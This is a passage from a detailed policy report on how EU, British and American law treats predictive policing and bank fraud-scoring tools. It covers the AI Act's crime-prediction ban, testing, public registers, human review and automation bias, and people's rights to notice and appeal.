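The ban had no enforcement rules for its first 18 months. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and allow fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Each country decides whether, and how much, its regulators can fine public bodies, so a police force that breaks the ban may face a smaller fine than its supplier, or none.

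In May 2026, EU countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of banned practices, found that most governments consulted saw no need for changes, mainly because nobody had much experience with the bans. Just over 10% of the 547 people and organisations answering a public consultation proposed further bans. Crime prediction was not among the subjects the Commission chose to monitor.

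The EU amended the list that summer. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment does not appear to change Article 5(1)(d), but it delays the duties on permitted high-risk systems until December 2027. A police tool that falls just outside the ban will therefore face few of the Act's other rules until then.

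### Five tools under the ban

| Tool | Does the ban apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary map | No | It rates places |
| Score for future violence | Unclear | It depends on the data behind the score |
| Mule-account score | Unclear | It depends on the data and on who runs the model |
| Scam-website classifier | No | It rates websites |
| Warning to likely victims | No | It estimates who will suffer a crime |

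A tool can lose its exemption if police change how they use it. If they add a street's burglary forecast to a score for someone who lives there, the Commission will treat the result as a prediction about that person. A score that predicts who will be a victim could also become illegal if police used it to choose suspects, as Chicago's police did with a list of people at risk of being killed.

The invented violence score described earlier uses a person's arrests, their age and whether someone once arrested with them has been shot. The Commission's closest example is a tool that rates children's risk of offending partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends, and it considers that tool likely to be illegal. But it accepts software that helps officials decide on a prisoner's early release by considering past offences and behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. Arrests for violence fall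 somewhere in between. An arrest is a verifiable event, but it may have been a mistake and is not evidence of the crime that the score predicts, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

The ban also covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people. A harm score like London's, which adds up points for past violence, would probably fall outside the ban even if London were in the EU, and a plain registry of suspected mules probably would too.

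The mule-account score is harder to classify. Calling it detection does not necessarily exempt it from the ban, even though the Commission describes the banned assessments as forward-looking. The Commission's examples of tools that would normally be illegal include a tax authority's model that looks for possible crimes in people's tax returns, using traits such as dual nationality and number of children. The problem is the model's use of such traits. By the same reasoning, the score for account R in the earlier example should be lawful, because it depends largely on payments from accounts that victims had reported. A score based on a customer being 19, new to the country and living in a particular area would probably be illegal if police produced it.

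If a bank produced that score, whether it was legal would depend on why the bank did so. The Commission thinks the ban can cover banks that work on behalf of the police, or that screen customers because anti-money-laundering law requires it. A bank that keeps to the data and human checks set out in that law does not break the ban. The ban does not cover a bank that profiles customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests. The same model could therefore be legal in one department of a bank and illegal in another, although losing an account harms a customer equally in both cases.

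### Bans in American cities and the attempt in Britain

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ban covers forecasts about places as well as people, but the city council can approve a tool if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the tool will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. Oakland passed a ban in early 2021, and both bans still appear to be in force. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but it is less clear how much of it survived a 2022 revision that let police use face recognition again. Los Angeles and Chicago stopped using their tools without banning them, so their police could adopt new ones without a change in the law.

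In Britain, the Green MP Siân Berry proposed a ban in June 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports that eight other MPs sponsored it. The amendment would have stopped police in England and Wales from predicting crime by profiling people or assessing their traits, "including the person's location, or past criminal behaviour". The European Parliament supported almost the same wording in 2023, before negotiations with governments added "solely" and removed the references to location and past crimes.

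Berry's wording would have banned most scores that predict future violence. Its effect on burglary maps is less certain, because a map can use the locations of past crimes without any information about the offenders. Without an exception for protecting victims, the amendment could also have banned tools that nearly everyone wants police to have, such as software that helps officers assess whether a violent man will attack his partner again. Those assessments rely heavily on his past violence.

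The bill has since become law, as Green peer Jenny Jones' page *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms. It appears not to include Berry's ban. By January 2026, peers were debating a much weaker amendment that would have made police publish records of the algorithms they use. Campaigners continue to call for a ban, including Amnesty International UK, which reports the support for its appeal in *19,403 people called on the UK to ban "crime predicting" technology*.

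### The argument for a wider ban

Amnesty wants to prohibit predictions about places as well as people. Its case and Berry's depend on four premises: police data are discriminatory, technical changes cannot remove the resulting harm, nobody has shown that the tools reduce crime, and safeguards short of a ban do not work. If all four are true, a ban would prevent serious harm with few drawbacks.

Amnesty supports the claim about discrimination mainly with stop-and-search and intelligence records. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, Amnesty argues that predictions based on these records create a feedback loop. It also criticises a model used by Essex Police for treating people's associates, mental health problems and drug use as signs of criminality. The best objection is that victims' burglary reports depend much less on officers'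 choices than records of drug searches do. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, replied to Amnesty that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. Victims' reports are biased too, as the simulation of Bogotá showed, but their biases can also leave poor areas with too few patrols. Amnesty's evidence therefore supports banning stop-and-search and intelligence records from these tools better than it supports banning all crime data from them.

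Berry overstated the problem when telling the House of Commons that predictive tools "will always need to be built on existing, flawed police data", or on flawed data from elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Developers can use gunshot injuries instead of arrests, and police can give less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. But these corrections are only partial, like the one researchers tried on the Bogotá data. A force that wants to use one should have to show that it works on the force's own data.

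Berry also argues that these tools violate privacy and the presumption of innocence even when they are accurate and unbiased. This is persuasive when police single someone out because of their friends or postcode, but much less so for a map of burglaries, because sending a patrol car to a street does not accuse anyone who lives there. Amnesty, however, argues that predictions about places treat whole communities as potential criminals, and that people avoid areas they know police are targeting. Both effects are possible, but ordinary hot spot patrols could cause them too.

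Sacha Deshmukh, Amnesty's British chief executive, said in one statement that evidence that predictive policing keeps people safe "just isn't there", and in another, quoted by National Technology News, that it "does not lower crime". The trials support only the first claim, because they were too small to rule out a useful effect. Amnesty also points out that West Midlands Police has admitted that its predictive mapping is wrong 80% of the time. Whether that is a poor result depends on how large an area and how long a period each prediction covers. Being right one time in five would be impressive if each prediction covered a single block on a single night, but useless if it covered a whole district over a month.

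The police chiefs call hot spot patrols an effective deterrent. This is largely true, but it does not show that forecasts make the patrols more effective. Opponents of a ban can fairly object that it would prevent the larger trials needed to find out. However, police can test a forecast's accuracy without sending anyone to the predicted areas, and Santa Cruz's rule answers much of the objection because it bans a tool only until there is good evidence for it.

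The claim that safeguards fail has some support in Britain, though the country has hardly tried strong ones. In 2022 a House of Lords committee described police use of algorithms as "a new Wild West". The government largely rejected its findings and pointed to existing checks and balances. Campaigners then warned that new data legislation would let police make many more decisions about people without human involvement. Peers were still asking for compulsory public records in January 2026, so nobody can yet know whether such records would work.

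Both supporters and opponents of a wider ban can cite a Dutch case. The probation service used OxRec, software that estimates whether someone will reoffend, about 44,000 times a year. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec as an example of the opportunities such tools offer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, used outdated data and broken privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to change the tool or stop using it. Supporters of a ban can argue that the checks came far too late for many people, while opponents can argue that the investigation did what it was supposed to do.

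Even if all four premises were true, police without predictive software would still have to decide where to patrol. They would probably use hot spot maps, which were less fair than the software in the Baltimore simulation. A ban on place-based software could therefore leave residents with as much bias or more, in a form that is harder to measure.

This objection is much weaker for scores about people. Chicago scored almost 400,000 people, far more than any police force could have formed hunches about, so the software created suspicion that would not otherwise have existed. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer whom Amnesty interviewed, argues that these systems make stereotypes look scientific and are especially harmful when police apply them to individuals. A ban is also easier to enforce than an accuracy requirement, since outsiders can find out whether a force scores people more easily than they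 can test the scores. There is a good case for banning scores that select people for police attention because of their associates or where they live, and for leaving out the qualifier "solely", which invites dispute. The case for banning burglary maps is weak unless they perform worse than the alternatives.

### Does the argument reach fraud detection?

Amnesty built its case on street policing, and much of that case does not apply to fraud. Stop-and-search records are not used to find a mule account like R. Bank alerts can still create a feedback loop, but banks can correct it by checking accounts at random, whereas police cannot search a random sample of people to correct their records.

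Fraud scoring is also harder to replace than a patrol forecast. Officers can still patrol without a forecast, but a bank could not examine millions of payments without software and would mostly wait for victims to complain. A ban on all fraud scoring would therefore change how investigators choose accounts and leave many victims unaware of the fraud, as most of the victims the FBI called had been.

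The argument does apply to fraud models that rely on who a customer is, as the Dutch childcare benefit model did. The Commission gives a very similar system as an example of illegal social scoring under Article 5(1)(c), which separately bans scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. In its example, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to identify suspected child benefit fraud, then stops payments and demands money back.

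A useful extension of Article 5(1)(d) would prohibit anyone, including a bank protecting its own money, from freezing or closing an account because of a fraud score based only on personal traits. Account R's score would remain lawful, and the 19-year-old would have the same protection whether the police or a bank ran the model.

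## Rules for the tools that remain lawful

Police can lawfully use most of the tools described so far. An innocent person's protection therefore depends on how police test a tool, what they disclose about it, who checks its flags and how a flagged person can object. The EU, Britain and the United States have rules or plans on most of these points, but some have not yet taken effect and others are only advice.

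### Testing before use

The EU's AI Act classifies several kinds of police tool as "high-risk". *Annex III* lists tools that estimate someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, and tools that profile people during an investigation. Suppliers will have to examine their training data for bias, test their tools before selling them and state how accurate they are. For most police tools, the supplier certifies its own compliance and no outside body checks the tests.

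Under *Article 27*, a police force must also assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The force has to identify the groups the tool is likely to affect, the harm they could suffer and how they could complain. It then sends the results to a national authority.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A tool already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but tools meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force that buys a mule-account tool this month could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

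It is also not obvious which tools are high-risk. The Commission consulted on its interpretation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Law Enforcement* gives examples of high-risk police tools, including deepfake detectors that check evidence and software that estimates a domestic violence victim's risk. It excludes burglary maps, programs that link similar crimes and number plate readers, although the Commission acknowledges that police could later use plate data to reconstruct people's journeys. Software that judged drivers by their routes, as the Border Patrol's does, would probably count as profiling.

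Nobody yet knows whether the duties work, but many of the people who must carry them out seem unprepared. FRA (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that many of those who build or use high-risk systems do not know how to systematically assess or reduce the risks to people's rights. The finding is based on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Since the 2026 amendments, users of AI systems, and not only suppliers of high-risk ones, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A bank might therefore be able to ask a sample of customers for their ethnicity instead of guessing it from postcodes.

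British police already have a duty to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using live face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept technical details secret for commercial reasons, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. Their reasoning applies to any tool a force buys, including one that scores bank accounts.

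Few forces have the staff to test software properly, which is part of the case for PoliceAI, a national centre the government launched on 10 June 2026. The launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, commits £75 million over three years and promises independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias. A laboratory will examine commercial and open-source tools and let forces try them on data before using them in real cases. But PoliceAI cannot forbid a tool, and chief officers will decide whether to use it. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), says the centre will "not make ethical judgements on whether an AI tool should be used".

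PoliceAI's first-year projects are mostly about paperwork and evidence, such as summarising case files and searching video. They do not include offender scores or mule-account tools, so a national test of those may be years away. According to the announcement, software in one trial reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which helped produce an early guilty plea. That is fast, but to measure accuracy someone would have to watch a sample of the footage and count what the software missed.

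Laboratory tests also cannot fix poor police records. In *Police.AI*, Glantz and Hüsch of RUSI, a British security think tank, warn that the government's wish to cut officers' paperwork could reduce the quality of the data the new tools depend on.

In April 2025, the White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test each tool, assess its impact and set up monitoring, and they must stop using any tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The rules cover the FBI and the Border Patrol, except for national security systems, but not the thousands of state and local police departments. An agency might also avoid the rules by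 arguing that a tool's flag is only a lead, and so not a principal basis for stopping anyone.

None of these rules sets a minimum precision. A supplier could truthfully report 99% accuracy for a mule-account tool even if most of its flags were wrong. Before acting on a new tool's flags, police should therefore run it on real accounts for a few months and investigate a random sample of its flags in each group of customers. Testing by simulation is cheaper but less reliable.

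### Public registers

The British government has promised a public register of the AI tools that police use, with a first version by autumn 2026. The register is supposed to state what each tool does, why police use it, what risks they have found and how they reduce those risks. No first version seems to have appeared by early December.

The register may omit the tools people most want to know about. Officials expect its disclosure policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which let police withhold information that could harm an investigation. Ministers expect every chief constable to complete the register and say they will act against any who do not, but have not said how. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* says it is highly likely that forces use tools that even PROBabLE Futures, a research project that maps police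 AI, has not documented.

A list of separate tools would also miss the effects of combining them. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) describes research at Northumbria University on the "chaining" of AI systems, in which one system's output goes into another. For example, one program might transcribe a victim's call, another extract the account number and a third score the account. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. A register could list each program as 95% accurate without showing the combined figure.

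The EU's database will be even less useful to the public because, according to *Article 49*, police tools go into a secure section that the public cannot see. The markings in Statewatch's *Annex II* show that suppliers of police tools also register less information than other suppliers. They may leave out the description of the data a tool uses and how it works, so officials with access to the secure section will not find it there either.

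Police have good reason to keep secret the exact conditions that trigger a flag. But a scammer would learn almost nothing useful from a tool's precision, its supplier or the number of accounts it flagged last year. A journalist or member of parliament would need that information to question a chief constable.

### Approval by elected councils

More than 20 American cities and counties require police to get the elected council's approval before buying or using surveillance technology. The American Civil Liberties Union has promoted these laws since 2016. Police typically have to publish a description of the technology and a policy for its use, attend a public hearing and report every year. This procedure lets people outside the police reject a tool before it harms anyone, which a register does not.

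Councils rely on officials to describe the technologies they vote on. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's surveillance law and compared it with those of five other cities. They found that in some notable cases, city staff did not recognise that a technology they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council could then approve a camera system without discussing the software that analysed its images.

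In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the city's controls by allowing police to use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. Supporters wanted police to respond faster to crime, and voters were entitled to agree. But a council will find it harder to refuse a tool that officers have used for a year and that has already led to arrests.

These laws also do not easily cover officers who use a free chatbot on their own phones. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, searched for American guidance on this and found no rule above the level of individual agencies. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about malware. An officer who pastes a suspect's bank statement into a chatbot and asks whether the account looks like a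 money mule's has in effect used a mule-account detection tool that nobody tested or approved.

### An independent regulator

Liberty, the group that challenged London's gangs database, wants binding rules for British police. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* contains eight demands:

- full transparency about police use of AI
- binding limits on the data that police feed into it
- compulsory independent testing before and during use
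- a named person who is accountable for each decision
- training for every officer who uses AI
- a traceable record of how a system reached its result
- a right for affected people to know and to challenge the decision
- a well-funded independent regulator to enforce all of this

PoliceAI partly meets the demands for testing and transparency, but it is a poor substitute for the regulator. The Home Office funds it, the College of Policing hosts it, and it is due to join the new National Police Service. It is supposed to get AI into use quickly and to find reasons not to use it. Its staff may do both jobs honestly, but if they rejected most of the tools they examined, they would be failing at the first. A regulator would not be responsible for getting AI into use, and it could order a force to stop using a tool.

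Courts and the data protection authority already have power over the police, but both mostly act after someone complains, and few people know when a tool has flagged them. The police can object that another regulator would slow them down. The EU avoids creating a new body by generally having data protection authorities supervise high-risk police tools. Britain could do the same if it also gave its authority the money and technical staff to do it.

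Liberty proposes a ban on systems that testers find discriminatory, but the proposal would need more detail before it could become law. Measures of fairness conflict, so the law or the regulator would have to state which measure applies to each use.

### Voluntary standards

Professional bodies have published advice that police can adopt without waiting for legislation. INTERPOL and UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, published the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It includes questionnaires that a force can use to judge its readiness and the risks of a particular tool. Europol's *AI bias in law enforcement* (2025) explains how bias enters a system at each stage and advises police to document their systems, test them repeatedly and train staff to evaluate results. In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice, a think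 tank, set up a task force on AI led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. The task force's 2025 principles call for tools that are reliable, secure, effective, fair and democratically accountable.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, covers data ethics and AI in its *New technology guidance and APPs published*. Police forces have some reason to follow such guidance because courts and inspectors can ask why they ignored it.

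This advice is most useful to a force that wants to do the work but lacks the expertise. It does little to restrain a force in a hurry, because the people who fill in the questionnaire are the same people who want the tool. No published study seems to compare error rates between forces that follow the toolkits and forces that do not.

### Human review and automation bias

Most of these frameworks rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. *Article 14* of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk tools so that reviewers can understand, override and stop them, and *Article 26* requires users to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The American memorandum also requires human oversight. Britain's police chiefs promise in *New AI centre to free up frontline time* that human judgement will "remain central".

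The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable without making them safe. According to eucrim's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, people interviewed by the EU's rights agency relied heavily on human oversight, which may fail if the overseers trust the tool too much.

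Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it properly. A reviewer may freeze an account because the tool wrongly flagged it, or overlook an obvious money mule because the tool raised no flag.

A German experiment with mammograms shows how strong the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, but the radiologists could all see the scans and so had the evidence they needed to disagree. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly.

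Field evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

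The hotline staff had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they often had information that contradicted the score. The radiologists had only the image that the supposed AI had also examined. The two studies differ in many other ways (one was an experiment with planted errors, for example), but the contrast fits the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials could not see why the model had flagged a family.

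Automation may not be the main reason people defer to advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 Dutch participants, in which the same advice was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the 904-person study, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The largest study, of civil servants, did not show this pattern, but it took place soon after the benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually careful. If people defer to any confident adviser, replacing a score with a colleague's recommendation will not solve the problem.

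The closest evidence from policing comes from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition. Officers checked each match before they approached anyone. Of the 42 matches that the researchers could assess, officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Human review removed many mistakes, but 14 of the 22 people stopped, nearly two-thirds, were not the person on the watchlist. The software has improved since then, but officers still have to judge a match in seconds.

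To disagree with a tool, a reviewer needs evidence that the tool did not use, such as a tenancy agreement or a phone call to the customer. It may also help if reviewers write down their own opinion of the account before they see the score.

Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who must clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to reach the customer. If a bank or police force cannot afford enough reviewers, it should raise the tool's threshold until the ones it has can review every flag properly.

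Reviewers' authority to release flagged accounts matters because releasing an account is riskier for them than freezing it. Someone who releases a real mule account may have to explain the decision after the next theft, whereas someone who confirms a flag on an innocent customer can blame the tool. A reviewer who needs a supervisor's permission to release an account, but not to freeze it, will tend to freeze it. Managers can reduce this pressure by requiring written reasons for confirming a flag as well as for rejecting one.

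Reviewers who often disagree with a tool are not necessarily doing well, because their overrides can be biased. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Police can measure the quality of review by adding accounts they know to be innocent to the queue and counting how many the reviewers confirm as mules. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray display. In the earlier example, careful reviewers raised the precision of a mule-account tool from 8% to 62%. If tired reviewers instead confirmed 98% of the flagged mules and 90% of the flagged innocent accounts, precision would reach only 8.9%.

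The law does not require such tests. The AI Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for face recognition and similar identification systems, and governments can exempt police from that requirement. The 2026 amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must support that understanding (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

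A careless human review can leave the flagged person with fewer rights than no review. European and British data protection law gives people extra protection against significant decisions made by software alone. In Britain, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police must normally tell the person about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives police forces a reason to call even a two-minute check meaningful, so regulators should ask them to prove that it was.

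### Notice, reasons and appeal

Even a good reviewer will miss some mistakes that only the account holder can explain. To correct them, the holder has to know that the police or a bank has acted (notice), understand why (reasons) and have someone else reconsider the decision (appeal). Each step depends on the one before it, since people cannot appeal against a decision they do not know about.

The AI Act generally requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. For police, *Article 26* refers instead to the EU's 2016 directive on police data, which lets countries allow police to delay or withhold information if telling someone would obstruct an investigation. *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the system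 is on the Act's high-risk list and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and national law can restrict the right further. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, criticises these conditions for narrowing the right.

Police object that notice can tip off criminals. If a bank tells a money mule that police are examining the account, the money will be gone within a day, and the gang will stop using the other accounts in the network. Detailed reasons for a flag could also teach criminals how to avoid the next one. For the same reason, anti-money-laundering law in the EU, Britain and the United States forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported as suspicious.

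The objection is convincing while police are still watching an account. It is much weaker after a freeze, because a customer whose card has stopped working knows that something has happened. A short notice could then give the reason for the freeze, the payments in question and a way to respond, without describing the model. It might read, "We are holding £300 that you received on 3 May because another customer reported it as stolen." An innocent landlord would know what to explain, while a scammer would learn little. Secrecy may still be justified if the notice would expose an informant or a wider investigation, but police should have to justify it in each case.

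The law could also require police to tell everyone they investigated because of a flag once the investigation is over. American law on phone tapping has a similar rule, which normally requires notice to the people named in the order within 90 days after the tapping ends, although a judge can postpone it. It would be better to delete flags that led to no investigation, because writing to every innocent customer about them would frighten many people for no benefit.

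Where police must keep their reasons secret, someone independent can examine those reasons on behalf of the person affected. The 2016 directive lets people ask the data protection authority to check whether the police were right to refuse them information. The authority may tell them only that it has carried out the check. This protects people better than no check, but people cannot correct a mistake in evidence they have never seen.

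### One mule-account tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores bank accounts for signs of money mule activity. The table shows who could stop an organisation from using it.

| User | Who could stop the tool before use | Who could stop it later |
|---|---|---|
| EU police force | The force itself, after its rights assessment | The authority that supervises police AI, or a court |
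| British police force | The chief officer | The data protection regulator or a court |
| FBI | The Justice Department, under the federal AI rules | The department or a court |
| American city police | The council, if the city has a surveillance law | The council or a court |
| Bank | The bank itself | Its regulators or a court |

In the EU, the rights assessment might not be compulsory for this tool. The Commission's examples exclude systems that detect suspicious transaction patterns from the high-risk category, even if investigators can link the transactions to a person. A tool becomes high-risk once it also assesses personal characteristics. The score for account R relied on fast transfers and payments from reported accounts, so it would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties. This is partly sensible, because such a score rests on evidence about conduct. But profiling under the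 Act includes analysis of behaviour, so a court might disagree with the Commission.

Banks' fraud-detection tools are more clearly exempt from the high-risk duties. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Its preamble also excludes the national units that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity, when those units carry out administrative tasks under anti-money-laundering law. A bank could therefore pass a fraud score to one of these units without anyone having to comply with the high-risk rules.

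Suppose the tool wrongly flags the student who collects rent from ten flatmates, and she loses access to her account. In the EU, she could ask her bank under data protection law whether an automated decision was involved and how it was made. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. In 2025, it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result. If the police produced the score with a high-risk tool, she could eventually use *Article 86* too. It is unclear whether anyone can do so before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

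In Britain, she could ask the police for the data they hold about her. The police could withhold it to protect an investigation, and she could then ask the data protection regulator to check the refusal. Her more practical route would be through the bank. If it had recorded her as a mule with Cifas, the fraud prevention body, the entry could stay for six years and lead other banks to refuse her. She could ask Cifas for a copy, complain to the bank and then take the case for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to remove the entry and compensate her. She would show the tenancy agreement and the ten payments, and the bank would have to justify its entry, without her having to prove at any stage that the algorithm was wrong.

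In the United States, the result would depend on who acted. If federal agents seized her money and wanted to keep it without going to court first, they would normally have to send her notice within 60 days, and she could then make them prove their case before a judge. Under the federal AI rules, agencies should also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If the bank closed her account, it would generally owe her no hearing, and it could not reveal that it had reported her. She might learn more if another bank refused her an account because of a report from a consumer data company. That bank would have to name the company, and she could then ask for her file and dispute its contents.
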